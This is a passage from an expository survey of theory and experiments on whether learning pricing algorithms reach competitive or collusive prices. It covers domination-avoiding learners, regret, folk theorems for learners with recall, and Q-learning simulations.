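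In the pricing table, the simplest case, pricing low is dominant, so after 100 rounds the high price has done worse than the low price in every round. A learner that meets the condition stops pricing high, and both sellers end up earning 5.

### Giving up actions that almost always lose

Action a is δ-dominated after t rounds if there is another action a′ such that a would have earned at least as much as a′ in at most δt of those rounds. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that the expected fraction of rounds in which it uses δ-dominated actions is at most ε over any long enough run. This must hold whatever its opponents do.

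The condition is weaker than the one in earlier proofs about mean-based learners. A mean-based learner almost never uses an action whose average payoff has fallen clearly behind another's. Suppose a earns 1 less than a′ in 70% of rounds and 1 more in the other 30%. A mean-based learner has to abandon a, but a domination-avoiding learner may keep it, because a earns more than a′ too often to count as dominated.

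Every mean-based learner is domination-avoiding in a finite game. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and any two unequal payoffs differ by at least 0.1. If action a does worse than action a′ in 96% of rounds, those rounds lower its average payoff relative to a′ by at least 0.096, and the other rounds can raise it by at most 0.04. Its average is therefore at least 0.056 lower, so a mean-based learner will rarely play it.

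Mean-based learning rules include fictitious play, Exponential Weights with a fixed learning rate, and Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to each action's total past payoff and picks the action with the highest result. Programs that run indefinitely often use a version of Exponential Weights whose learning rate falls over time. This version is not mean-based, because it gives early rounds more weight than later ones instead of following the plain average. Nisan and Zerah prove that it is still domination-avoiding.

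Learners with vanishing swap regret also belong to the class. If a seller kept choosing action a when a′ almost always did better, replacing a with a′ in those rounds would have raised its profit, so its swap regret could not vanish. No such learner can be mean-based, so the new definition covers two families that do not overlap.

### From dominated actions to competitive prices

Most pricing games have no dominant action, so the argument has to proceed in stages. Iterated elimination first deletes every dominated action, meaning one that earns less than some other single action whatever the other players do. More actions may be dominated in the smaller game that remains, so the deletion is repeated until no dominated actions are left.

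Nisan and Zerah prove that when domination-avoiding learners play any finite game, with any number of players, the share of rounds in which they use actions removed by iterated elimination tends to zero. Players first give up actions that do worse than a particular alternative whatever the other players do. As those actions become rare, actions that were good only against them start to do worse than an alternative in almost every round, and players give these up too.

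The usual model for testing pricing algorithms has logit demand, in which a seller with a higher price loses some of its customers but not all of them. If sellers 1 and 2 offer products of quality v at prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1's market share is

exp(μ(v − p₁)) / [exp(μ(v − p₁)) + exp(μ(v − p₂)) + exp(μv₀)],

where μ measures how sensitive buyers are to price and v₀ is the value of buying from neither. To keep the numbers simple, suppose buyers always buy from one of the two (so the last term disappears), production costs nothing and μ = 1. A seller that charges p against a rival charging r then earns

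p / (1 + exp(p − r)).

This profit rises with p until p − 1 = exp(r − p) and then falls, so the two sellers are in equilibrium when both charge 2. They split the market and earn 1 each. This competitive price is above the cost of zero because neither seller loses all its customers by charging slightly more than the other.

Suppose that no seller can charge more than 5. The best reply to 5 is about 3.93, and the best reply to any lower price is lower. Raising a price above 3.93 therefore reduces a seller's profit, whatever the rival charges. Once both sellers have given up prices above 3.93, the highest price either faces is 3.93, and the best reply to that is 3.16. Similarly, the best reply to a price of zero is 1.28, so any price below 1.28 earns less than 1.28 does, whatever the rival charges.

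| Step | Lowest price left | Highest price left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 2.35 |

Both limits approach 2, and near 2 each step roughly halves the remaining distance. If sellers can charge only certain prices, the process stops slightly before 2 is the only price left. With prices in steps of 0.1, for example, 2.0 and 2.1 both survive, because each is the best reply to itself.

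Nisan and Zerah prove the general version for two sellers with equal costs and equally good products, whether or not buyers can choose to buy from neither. If neighbouring prices are at most ε apart and the range includes the competitive price, only prices within 2ε of the competitive price survive. The share of rounds in which two domination-avoiding sellers charge any other price therefore tends to zero.

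### An older result for more sellers

The link between learning and elimination long predates pricing software. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) studied games in which a higher choice by one player makes a higher choice more attractive to the others. They called learning adaptive if, for every date T, there is a later date after which players choose only actions they could justify by what their rivals have done since T. Fictitious play, Bayesian learning and best responding to the last round are all adaptive. They proved that adaptive players end up between the lowest and the highest Nash equilibrium. They developed the approach for games in general in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games* (1991).

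Price competition with logit demand fits their theory if we replace profits with their logarithms, which doesn't change which of two prices earns more. They showed that it has only one equilibrium for any number of sellers, even if the sellers' costs differ. Suppose there were two equilibria, one with higher prices than the other, and consider the seller whose price rises most from the lower to the higher. If every seller raised its price by that amount, market shares would stay the same, but a further increase would be less attractive to this seller than it was at the lower equilibrium. The others actually raise their prices by less, which makes an increase less attractive still. Since this seller had no reason to change its price at the lower equilibrium, it would want to cut its price at the higher one, which therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

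The reassuring result extends beyond two identical sellers. Nisan and Zerah's theorem on elimination applies to any finite game, and Milgrom and Roberts's work shows that elimination in this game leaves only prices between the lowest and highest equilibrium on the sellers' list of possible prices. Domination-avoiding sellers therefore end up in that range, however many there are and whatever their costs. If the list is fine enough, both equilibria are close to the single equilibrium of the continuous game. Adding sellers also makes that equilibrium more competitive. In the example above, a third seller would lower the competitive price from 2 to 1.5.

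Adaptive players must eventually stop making unjustified choices, except on isolated dates when they experiment, whereas domination-avoiding learners can keep making them forever as long as those choices become rare enough. The domination-avoiding condition therefore suits programs that choose at random and never give any price a probability of exactly zero.

### Why low external regret is not enough

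A seller whose external regret vanishes does at least as well in the long run as it would have with any fixed price. This guarantee does not keep prices down, although it sounds stronger than avoiding actions that almost always lose. Nisan and Zerah prove that in the logit market where buyers always buy, some learners with vanishing external regret reach arbitrarily high prices when they play each other. Uri Nadav and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2010 that such learners can also keep prices high when the cheaper seller takes the whole market.

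The construction uses two prices, one moderately high and one extremely high, and in each round both sellers charge the same one. Suppose they both charge 3 in seven of every eight rounds and 21 in the eighth. They split the market each time, so each earns 1.5 when the price is 3 and 10.5 when it is 21, an average of 2.625 per round.

No fixed price would have done better against the same rival. A seller who always charged about 2.8 would undercut the rival in every round but give up nearly all the profit from the special rounds, earning 1.70 on average. A seller who always charged about 18 would earn a lot in the special rounds but sell almost nothing in the others, earning 2.14 on average. Neither seller has external regret, although both always charge more than the competitive price of 2. To keep prices above any chosen level, we can raise both prices and make the special rounds rarer.

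Swap regret detects the pattern because it is calculated separately for each price. Whenever a seller charged 21, its rival did too, and charging 18 would have earned the seller 17.15 instead of 10.5. Whenever it charged 3, a price of 2.56 would have earned slightly more. Making both replacements would have raised its average earnings by 0.88 a round, so these sellers have large swap regret. They are also not domination-avoiding, because they charged 21 even though 18 would have earned more in every round, including those in which the rival charged 3 and neither price would have sold much.

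Learners that behave like this are easy to specify. Each follows the schedule as long as the other does, and otherwise switches to an ordinary low-regret algorithm. But two firms are unlikely to arrive at the same schedule independently, and the switch can act as a punishment. The theorem therefore gives us more reason to doubt external regret as a test for collusion than to think that ordinary low-regret software colludes. When Nisan and Zerah simulated Exponential Weights and Follow the Perturbed Leader in a logit market, both settled on the competitive price.

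Bichler and colleagues had already proved a similar result for mean-based learners, including those that observe only the profit from the price they set. In symmetric markets with linear, logit or all-or-nothing demand, these learners almost surely converge to the competitive price or one close to it.

### When only one seller learns

These guarantees require every seller to follow a suitable rule. Suppose that in the logit example seller A always charges 5, whatever seller B does, and B uses any algorithm whose external regret vanishes. B then settles on its best reply, 3.93. B earns 2.93 a round and A earns 1.27, both more than the 1 each would earn at the competitive price.

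A could earn 2.16 by cutting its price to 3.16, but only until B adjusted. By keeping its price at 5, A teaches B that high prices are profitable, just as the player who kept choosing the dominated action Up taught its opponent to answer Right. This doesn't contradict the result on domination-avoiding sellers, because A isn't one. A keeps charging 5 even though, once B has settled down, 3.16 would do better round after round.

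*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the buyers. Prices can be as high as 1, the monopoly price, and the competitive price is close to zero. A can draw its price at random from a fixed distribution. If A always charged the same price, B would undercut it slightly and take all the buyers.

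Under one suitable distribution, A charges 1 with probability 0.37 and otherwise chooses a price between 0.37 and 1, so that its price exceeds any given p in that range with probability 0.37/p. B therefore earns 0.37 on average at every price p in the range, because it sells with probability 0.37/p. A slight change in A's probabilities makes a price just below 1 the best choice for B. B then sells only when A charges 1, and earns about 0.37 a round. A sells in the other rounds and also earns about 0.37 a round, averaged over all rounds. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, which matches a numerical estimate by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues of how high prices can go in this setting.

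Prices can stay high even if A doesn't find the best distribution and seeks only its own profit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price whenever B has vanishing external regret and A earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Their motivating example is a firm that enters a market where a rival's algorithm is already running and looks for the most profitable response to it. The proven constants are small, but both sellers get a fixed share of the monopoly revenue however finely prices are divided. The result also holds for logit demand if buyers are sensitive enough to price.

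If B's swap regret vanishes too, the two algorithms can form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each firm chooses its algorithm. B's play is already close to a best reply to a fixed distribution. A cannot gain much from a cleverer strategy either, because in the long run no strategy does noticeably better against such a learner than the best fixed distribution. Low swap regret therefore protects buyers only if every seller has it.

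Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use this result to challenge a common view in economics that prices above the competitive level come either from threats or from a seller's failure to optimise. A makes no threats, since it never reacts to B, and it maximises its profit given B's algorithm. They suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include such cases.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that the outcome is non-competitive but not collusive, because collusion needs at least two participants and B only learns the best price for the demand it faces, as any good pricing algorithm should. A definition that counted this as collusion would leave B no acceptable way to set prices. Hartline also rejects the defence of A as a reasonable optimiser, because planning around the rival's reactions is the behaviour that must be restrained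 for prices to be competitive.

Hartline's argument about B is convincing, and it fits Harrington's definition of collusion, since A neither rewards nor punishes B. But buyers still pay the high price, and Hartline acknowledges that a regulator may be unable to distinguish a seller that manipulates its rival from one that has naively fixed its prices. Hartline concludes that regulation would have to cover both, which matters for audits based on regret.

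### Where the guarantee stops

Whether a learner is domination-avoiding depends on what its actions would have earned, which it may not have observed. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program play the pricing table and see only their own profits. They always try the same price in the same round, so high always earns 10 and low always earns 5. Neither ever tries low against a high price, which would have earned 13. Both keep pricing high, even though low would have earned more in every round. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work by Hansen and colleagues that traces high prices among identical learners to this kind of symmetric exploration. It would explain why UCB kept prices high only when every seller ran the same version. Bichler and colleagues found that the effect became much weaker with more than three sellers. As with the radio operators, random choices make copies less likely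 to keep taking the same action.

The form of demand also matters. If the cheaper seller takes the whole market, prices of 5 and 4.9 both earn nothing whenever the rival charges less than 4.9. So 4.9 does not beat 5 in every case, and neither does any other price. Iterated elimination as Nisan and Zerah define it therefore cannot remove even the first price, and their theorem does not rule out high prices in this market. The proofs for mean-based learners still rule them out, because they rely on average payoffs.

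Even where the theorem applies, it describes only the long run and doesn't limit how long high prices last. A seller stops charging 3.5 only after its rival has charged less than 3.93 for long enough to outweigh the record of the rival's earlier prices, and each later step has to wait for the one before. Nisan and Zerah's simulations used 15 prices and ran for a million rounds, which would take 19 years if sellers changed prices every ten minutes.

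The guarantee still holds if the only change is that sellers have memory. Suppose a seller in the pricing table remembers both prices from the last round and runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of the four possible histories. The learner for "both priced high" may be active in thousands of rounds. Pricing low would have earned 3 more than pricing high in each of those rounds, so it learns to price low, and the other three learners do the same. Nisan and Zerah prove that the result holds for any finite number of remembered situations. If an action has almost always earned less than another overall, it must also have almost always earned less in every situation that comes up often, and the rare situations account for few rounds.

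Each of these learners evaluates a price only by the profit from the same round. If the learner for "both priced high" cuts its price, it records a profit of 13. If the rival responds, the lower profits that follow go to the learners for other histories, so no part of the program connects them with the cut.

A program with foresight accounts for how its current price affects its later profits. Q-learning adds the estimated value of the next situation to the immediate profit. After both sellers have priced high, such a program may therefore turn down the 13 from a price cut to protect its later profits. It then repeatedly chooses an action that earns less in the current round than the alternative, which a domination-avoiding learner cannot do. Nisan and Zerah compare their learners to children who fail the marshmallow test, in which a child who waits before eating one treat gets a second.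 They regard this lack of foresight as the main limitation of their result, and expect "sufficiently clever" agents to overcome it and be able to collude.

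## How can learners that remember past play come to collude?

In the pricing table, a seller that uses fictitious play always prices low. The same rule can keep both prices high if the seller uses it to choose a strategy for the repeated game instead of a price for the next round.

### Fictitious play over strategies

Suppose each seller picks one of two strategies and keeps to it throughout a repeated game. A seller using the punishing strategy sets a high price until either seller sets a low one, then sets a low price forever. A seller using the other strategy always sets a low price. Two punishing sellers can sustain high prices if the discount factor δ is at least 3/8, so we use δ = 1/2.

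A seller that always prices low against a punishing rival earns 13 in the first round and 5 in every later round. With δ = 1/2, the first round counts for half of the discounted average, so the average is 9. The punishing seller earns 2 in the first round and 5 in every later round, for an average of 3.5. The table gives all the averages, with seller A's first.

| | B punishes | B always prices low |
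|---|---|---|
| **A punishes** | 10, 10 | 3.5, 9 |
| **A always prices low** | 9, 3.5 | 5, 5 |

Neither strategy is dominant here, unlike pricing low in the stage game. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both sellers punish and one where both always price low. If a seller believes that its rival punishes with probability q, it expects 10q + 3.5(1 − q) from punishing and 9q + 5(1 − q) from always pricing low. Punishing is better if q is above 0.6.

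The outcome of fictitious play now depends on the sellers' starting beliefs. If both start with weight 2 on the punishing strategy and 1 on always pricing low, each believes that its rival will choose the punishing strategy with probability 0.67. Both then choose it themselves, and every further game reinforces the belief. If they start with equal weights, both always price low, and further games reinforce that too. One confident seller can also lead the other to switch to the punishing strategy. If A starts with weights 4 and 1 and B with equal weights, A chooses the punishing strategy in the first game and B prices low. B's belief that its rival will punish then rises to 0.67 and A's falls to 0.67, so both choose the punishing strategy from the second game onwards.

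For other discount factors, the required belief is 3(1 − δ)/(5δ). It is 1 at δ = 3/8, where punishing is worthwhile only if the rival is certain to punish, and it falls to 0.07 at δ = 0.9.

The example assumes that sellers can observe each other's strategies, but real sellers observe only prices. When two sellers both punish price cuts, the record contains only high prices. A seller would see the same record if its rival always priced high and never punished, and in that case it should undercut in every round. If sellers remember only one round, the record covers the rival's response to just one of the four possible histories, so 8 of the 16 possible strategies are consistent with it. A seller can't find out whether its rival punishes until one of them cuts its price.

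### Smooth fictitious play with recall

In *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality*, Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem by having sellers learn a separate response to each recent history. With one round of recall in the pricing table, a seller keeps four records, one for each pair of prices the two sellers could have charged in the previous round. In each record, it counts how often each seller, itself included, went on to price high. It treats these frequencies as fixed strategies and, for each price, adds the profit it would earn now to the discounted profit that would follow if both sellers then priced high at the recorded frequencies. It chooses between the prices with the logit formula and updates the record for the history that has just occurred.

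With no recall, this is ordinary smooth fictitious play. The Bayesian learning about whole strategies that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied in 1993 is at the other extreme. The domination-avoiding sellers with memory also had a separate learner for each history, but those learners counted only the current round's profit.

Suppose both sellers have always priced low after any round that contained a low price, and each has priced high nine times out of ten after rounds with two high prices. With δ = 1/2, and ignoring the smoothing, pricing high after two high prices is worth 8.80 on average and pricing low is worth 8.60. If each had priced high again only eight times out of ten, pricing high would be worth 7.88 and pricing low 8.20, so a seller would do better to undercut. The two choices are worth the same when the frequency of pricing high again is √(3/(8δ)).

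| Discount factor | Required belief that the rival punishes, when choosing strategies | Required frequency of high prices after two high prices, when learning by history |
|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| **0.5** | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| **0.7** | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| **0.9** | 0.07 | 0.65 |

Patience makes high prices easier to learn in both cases. But the last column never falls below 0.61, because when both sellers often slip, high prices soon end anyway, leaving little future profit to protect.

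Chang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Collusion*, sets out the model in full and reports a similar effect of patience. Chang solved equations for the average motion of two identical sellers that see only whether both priced high in the last round. Depending on their starting records, the sellers ended up either always pricing low or using the punishing strategy. The range of starting points that led to the punishing strategy grew as the discount factor rose from 0.7 to 0.9. For Q-learners, that range was larger still and hardly changed with the discount factor. But Q-learners could also settle on two strategies that are not equilibria, one of which is to always price high.

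### A folk theorem with a small print

The main theorem of Cartea and colleagues applies to any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. Players that recall enough rounds, are patient enough and make few enough mistakes have a non-zero probability of learning strategies whose average payoffs are close to that combination. These strategies also form an approximate subgame perfect equilibrium, so no player can gain much by departing from them, whatever has happened in earlier rounds. A seller would therefore be willing to carry out its threats.

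The proof builds on a 2016 result by Mehmet Barlo, Guilherme Carmona and Hamid Sabourian that patient players with finite recall can sustain such payoffs in equilibrium without randomising. Cartea and colleagues add that beliefs close enough to such an equilibrium tend to move towards it. Because choices are partly random, the learners always have some chance of getting that close.

The theorem guarantees only a non-zero probability of reaching a particular equilibrium, and Chang acknowledges that this probability can be negligible. The theorem also doesn't single out high prices, because the range of payoffs in the pricing table runs from 5 each to 10 each. The probability of reaching an equilibrium can be brought close to 1 if the players' beliefs start near it and carry enough weight that a few unusual rounds barely change them, but this is just as true of the equilibrium with low prices.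 Cartea and colleagues conclude that competition authorities are right to be concerned about algorithmic collusion. Their theorem supports this only by showing that collusion can't be ruled out, since it would hold even if the probability were one in a billion.

The payoffs in the theorem can also differ greatly from what the sellers earn over time. The theorem uses discounted profits, starting from a round in which the sellers are already cooperating. Suppose two punishing sellers each choose the wrong price in 1% of rounds. Either seller's mistake ends the high prices, but only two simultaneous mistakes can restore them. High prices then last about 50 rounds at a time, and punishments last about 10,000. If prices change every ten minutes, high prices last about eight hours and punishments about 69 days. With δ = 1/2, each seller's discounted average profit is about 9.85 when measured from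 a cooperative round. The long-run average is only 5.07, and buyers face low prices almost all the time.

A more forgiving strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, avoids this. A seller using it prices high if both sellers charged the same price in the last round, and low otherwise. After a mistake, both sellers price low once and then return to high prices. With the same 1% of mistakes, both price high in 96% of rounds. But the punishment lasts only one round, so a seller that undercuts gains 3 now and loses 5 in the next round. This deters undercutting only if δ is at least 0.6.

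Cartea and colleagues limit their theorem to repeated potential games. In Chang's version, the potential serves to prove that play settles down from any starting point, and a lemma states that a potential game keeps a potential when players with bounded recall repeat it. The lemma appears to fail in the pricing table. Suppose A always prices high, while B starts high and then copies A's last price. With δ = 1/2, consider four changes of strategy in turn:

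- A switches to always pricing low, and its average falls from 10 to 9.
- B switches to always pricing high, and its average falls from 3.5 to 2.
- A returns to always pricing high, and its average falls from 13 to 10.
- B returns to copying, and its average stays at 10.

Both sellers are back where they started, so the changes in a potential would have to add up to zero, but they add up to −5.5. The proof that play always settles therefore seems to need a further condition. The folk theorem may not need one, since its central step concerns only play near an equilibrium.

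### Q-learners that start near an equilibrium

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) drops the restriction to potential games. It covers Q-learning and a family of gradient methods, which shift probability towards strategies with higher estimated payoffs. The players may have to estimate the payoffs from experience.

Their result applies to strict equilibria, in which any departure lowers a player's payoff. For the punishing strategy at δ = 1/2, a Q-learner would estimate total discounted profit as follows.

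| Last round | Price high | Price low |
|---|---|---|
| **Both priced high** | 20 | 18 |
| **Anything else** | 7 | 10 |

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that if Q-learners start with estimates close enough to those of a strict equilibrium, and adjust them in small enough steps, they will very probably favour the equilibrium actions in every later round. Patient players with enough recall have strict equilibria close to every payoff combination in the folk theorem's range, except those that leave someone at the guaranteed minimum. Q-learners can therefore sustain any of these outcomes. For gradient methods, the theorem covers only behaviour after histories that occur during play. If nobody cuts a price, the learners get no evidence of what would follow a cut.

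This shows that learners can keep colluding, but not that they will come to collude, because the Q-learners in the theorem favour the collusive actions from the start. Always pricing low is also a strict equilibrium. Its estimates are 7 for a high price and 10 for a low one after every history, and Q-learners that start near those values will very probably stay there. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues call algorithmic collusion "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning", but their theorem gives no reason to expect it more than competition. They leave open how large the region around each equilibrium is, which would help to estimate how likely learners are to end up there.

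*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can move from low prices to high ones in one simple case. Two sellers who remember one round use the same table of estimates, and at first they favour low prices after every history. The starting estimates must also be optimistic, within certain limits. The following example uses the pricing table with δ = 0.7 and meets these conditions.

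| Last round | Price high | Price low |
|---|---|---|
| **Both priced low** | 20 | 25 |
| **Both priced high** | 30 | 32 |

The sellers begin by pricing low. Permanently low prices are worth 5/(1 − 0.7) = 16.7, so their estimate of 25 for a low price falls. Once it drops below 20, their estimate for a high price, both sellers try a high price. After both have priced high, they estimate 32 for a low price and 30 for a high one, so they go back to a low price and then alternate between the two. Alternating pulls the 32 down towards 23.5, and when it drops below 30, both sellers keep their prices high and are now playing win-stay, lose-shift.

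The condition isn't far-fetched, because programmers often use optimistic starting values to make a learner try every action. But in this version the sellers never explore at random, and because they share a table they always charge the same price. They never learn what happens when one undercuts the other, so their readiness to punish comes entirely from the starting estimates. Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to sellers that explore a little, but the theorem still depends on the shared table and suitable starting values.

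### Which equilibrium lasts

Learners that keep experimenting will eventually leave any equilibrium, so another approach is to ask where they spend most of their time. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, answer this for a rule with four steps, which players repeat in every epoch:

1. **Play.** Each player keeps its strategy fixed for many rounds and records what it observes.
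2. **Test.** With a fixed probability, the player checks whether its belief about the others' strategies fits the record.
3. **Revise.** If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player may still draw a new one, and is less likely to do so the higher the payoff it expects.
4. **Respond.** The player adopts a smoothed best response to its belief, taking future rounds into account.

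Learning by testing beliefs goes back to a 2003 paper by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. The exploration in the third step is new. A player whose belief has passed the test explores with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, V is the discounted payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function. When one player explores, its behaviour usually changes, and the others' beliefs start to fail their tests. All the players then search at random until beliefs and behaviour match again.

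Suppose the search can end only at the two equilibria of the strategy table, and ends at low prices nine times out of ten. Let f be the average profit divided by 5, so that f is 1 when both sellers price low and 2 when both price high. The table shows roughly what happens if the sellers start with low prices, test their beliefs after nearly every epoch and search quickly.

| ξ | Chance that a seller explores at low prices | Chance that a seller explores at high prices | Share of epochs with high prices | Epochs until high prices first appear |
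|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 10% | 1% | 53% | 50 |
| **0.01** | 1% | 0.01% | 92% | 500 |
| **0.001** | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 99% | 5,000 |

Sellers charge high prices most of the time in the long run, even though they rarely find them by exploring, because sellers that earn more explore less. As ξ approaches zero, the players spend almost all epochs in what Wang and Wu call stochastically stable states. But a smaller ξ also makes the sellers take longer to leave low prices. It lengthens each epoch too, since tests must become more reliable as exploration becomes rarer. In this example, with ξ = 0.01, a test must give the wrong answer less than once in ten billion times.

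### Why the least satisfied player decides

Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable states are approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest f(V) among the players. The player with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to explore and upset the equilibrium. Suppose one equilibrium gives two sellers 12 and 6, and another gives them 8 and 7. If both sellers use the same f, the second equilibrium lasts longer, despite its lower total, because its worse-off seller earns 7 instead of 6.

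A seller can influence which equilibrium is selected by being harder to satisfy. Suppose the first seller divides its profit by ten before applying the common f. Its values in the two equilibria are then 1.2 and 0.8, the lowest in each, and the first equilibrium lasts longer. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, had already proved both results for one-shot games. Their version would lead to low prices in the pricing table, because the stage game has only the low-price equilibrium. Strategies for the repeated game add the equilibria with high prices, which the same exploration rule then favours.

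Players can follow the rule without knowing each other's payoffs, yet it leads to approximate equilibria in a very wide class of games. This is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem because the players search at random. The search may take a very long time.

### Longer recall

Wang and Wu also prove that if players recall one more round, with the same learning parameters, the lowest value of f(V) in the selected equilibrium rises or stays the same. Players with longer recall can copy any shorter-recall strategy by ignoring the oldest round. Extra recall therefore adds equilibria without removing any, so the best equilibrium cannot be worse than before. The result applies to the payoffs players expect, which may differ slightly from what they earn.

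Remembering more than one round need not help sellers collude. In the pricing table, one round of memory is enough to support payoffs of 10 each when δ is at least 3/8, and no equilibrium can give the worse-off seller more. What the players remember can matter as well as how far back they remember. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) models competing reinforcement learners and compares algorithms that condition only on last round's price with those that condition on a richer summary of the past. When the algorithms condition only on the price, the stage game's payoffs determine whether they can learn its Nash equilibrium. Conditioning on the richer summary may prevent them from learning it even when the payoffs would otherwise allow it.

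Longer recall also makes learning much slower. Two sellers with 15 prices each have 225 possible histories with one round of recall, 50,625 with two and more than 11 million with three. If prices change every ten minutes, going through all the two-round histories once would take nearly a year, and going through all the three-round histories would take 217 years. Wang and Wu's test needs repeated observations of each history, and they acknowledge that the growing number of histories limits the method.

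### When is collusion inevitable?

Wang and Wu apply their theorem to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and produce whole units, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16, which is a Nash equilibrium. If each produces 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18, the most they can earn together. But a firm that raises its output from 3 to 4 earns 20 for one round.

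To show that collusion is possible, Wang and Wu construct an equilibrium in which firms restrict output and return to the Nash quantities for a fixed number of rounds whenever any firm deviates. In the example, with two rounds of punishment, a firm that cheats gains 2 once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. Cheating is unprofitable if δ + δ² is above 1, which requires δ above 0.62. This equilibrium gives each firm a profit of about 18, so an equilibrium that gives some firm only 16 cannot have the highest minimum profit, and the learning rule does not select it.

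By the general theorem, if firms are patient enough, recall enough rounds and observe each other's output with little enough noise, there are learning parameters for which every stochastically stable state is collusive. In these states, even the firm with the lowest profit earns more than the lowest profit in the Nash equilibrium. If the firms have identical costs and the Nash equilibrium is symmetric, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest they could earn while all producing the same amount. The firms only have to experiment less when they are doing well, which is an ordinary thing to program, and don't have to aim for high joint profit.

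Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions, but the conditions are demanding. The theorem shows that suitable learning parameters exist, but not what happens with the parameters firms would actually choose. The firms must know how profits depend on everyone's output, use the same exploration function, and keep their strategies fixed during the same epochs. To gather enough data about the opening rounds, they must also restart the game together from an empty history several times in each epoch, which Wang and Wu acknowledge requires coordination. Competitors would already have to agree on a lot to arrange all this, although a single software supplier could impose it on its customers.

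### From the theorems to a market

The four results make different assumptions about what the sellers observe, how they start and what they have in common.

| | Sellers observe | Starting point | Sellers share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cartea and colleagues** | All past actions and their own payoff function | Any | Learning rule and length of recall | Some chance of learning each outcome in the folk theorem's range |
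| **Askenazi-Golan and colleagues** | All past actions, or in some cases a public signal | Near the equilibrium | Type of learning rule | High chance of staying there |
| **Bertrand and colleagues** | All past actions | Low prices and optimistic estimates | One table of estimates | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| **Wang and Wu** | Outputs with little noise, and the payoff model | Any | Learning rule, exploration function, epochs and restarts | Collusion in almost all epochs as exploration vanishes |

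Patience is probably the easiest condition to meet. A firm that discounts profits by 10% a year and changes prices every ten minutes has a discount factor of about 0.999998 per round. But collusion depends on the discount factor in the program, which a designer may set much lower to speed up learning.

How much learners can observe of each other's play depends on the market. Online shops can read each other's posted prices, but suppliers that negotiate private discounts cannot see what their rivals charge. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues note that when each player sees a different private signal, an exact equilibrium may require players to keep revising their beliefs about what the others have seen. Learners with finite recall generally cannot do this, and they may settle on strategies that would not be an equilibrium for players with unlimited memory.

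None of the theorems gives the probability that ordinary pricing programs, started in an ordinary way, will collude within a year. Cartea and colleagues give no useful lower bound on the chance of collusion, and Askenazi-Golan and colleagues don't calculate how close to an equilibrium the learners have to start. Wang and Wu predict where learners spend their time, but only in the limit where exploration vanishes and the time it takes to have an effect grows without bound. Chang calls the thesis's results "highly asymptotic" and adds that firms would still need some way to arrive at the same memory length.

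The results also provide little information about sellers that learn differently from each other. In the pricing table, one domination-avoiding seller is enough to prevent lasting high prices. It ends up pricing low in almost every round, so a rival that remembers the past and plans ahead can do no better than to price low too.

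## What have experiments with pricing algorithms found?

In simulated markets, ordinary Q-learners with a one-round memory usually end up charging high prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) established this, and most later research extends or disputes that study. Its market has two sellers with a unit cost of 1 and logit demand. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, is about 1.93. Each seller chooses from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It has to estimate 3,375 values, one for each combination of its next price and the two prices from the previous round. Its discount factor δ is 0.95.

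The sellers start by choosing prices at random and then experiment less and less. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price was 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. A run ended when both sellers' preferred prices for every possible price history had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. When exploration faded somewhat faster, this took 850,000 rounds on average, or 16 years if prices change every ten minutes.

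Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is a seller's average profit once learning has ended, πᴺ is the competitive profit and πᴹ is the monopoly profit. The gain averaged 85% over 1,000 runs of the main experiment. It stayed between 70% and 90% when they varied the learning rate and the speed at which exploration faded. Monopoly profit is 51% above competitive profit in this market, so a gain of 85% means that each seller earned about 44% more than under competition. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

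The folk theorems for learners don't establish how often such outcomes occur. The sellers here started with neutral estimates, calculated as if their rival set prices at random, and still ended up charging more than the competitive price in almost every run.

### Punishment or a failure to learn

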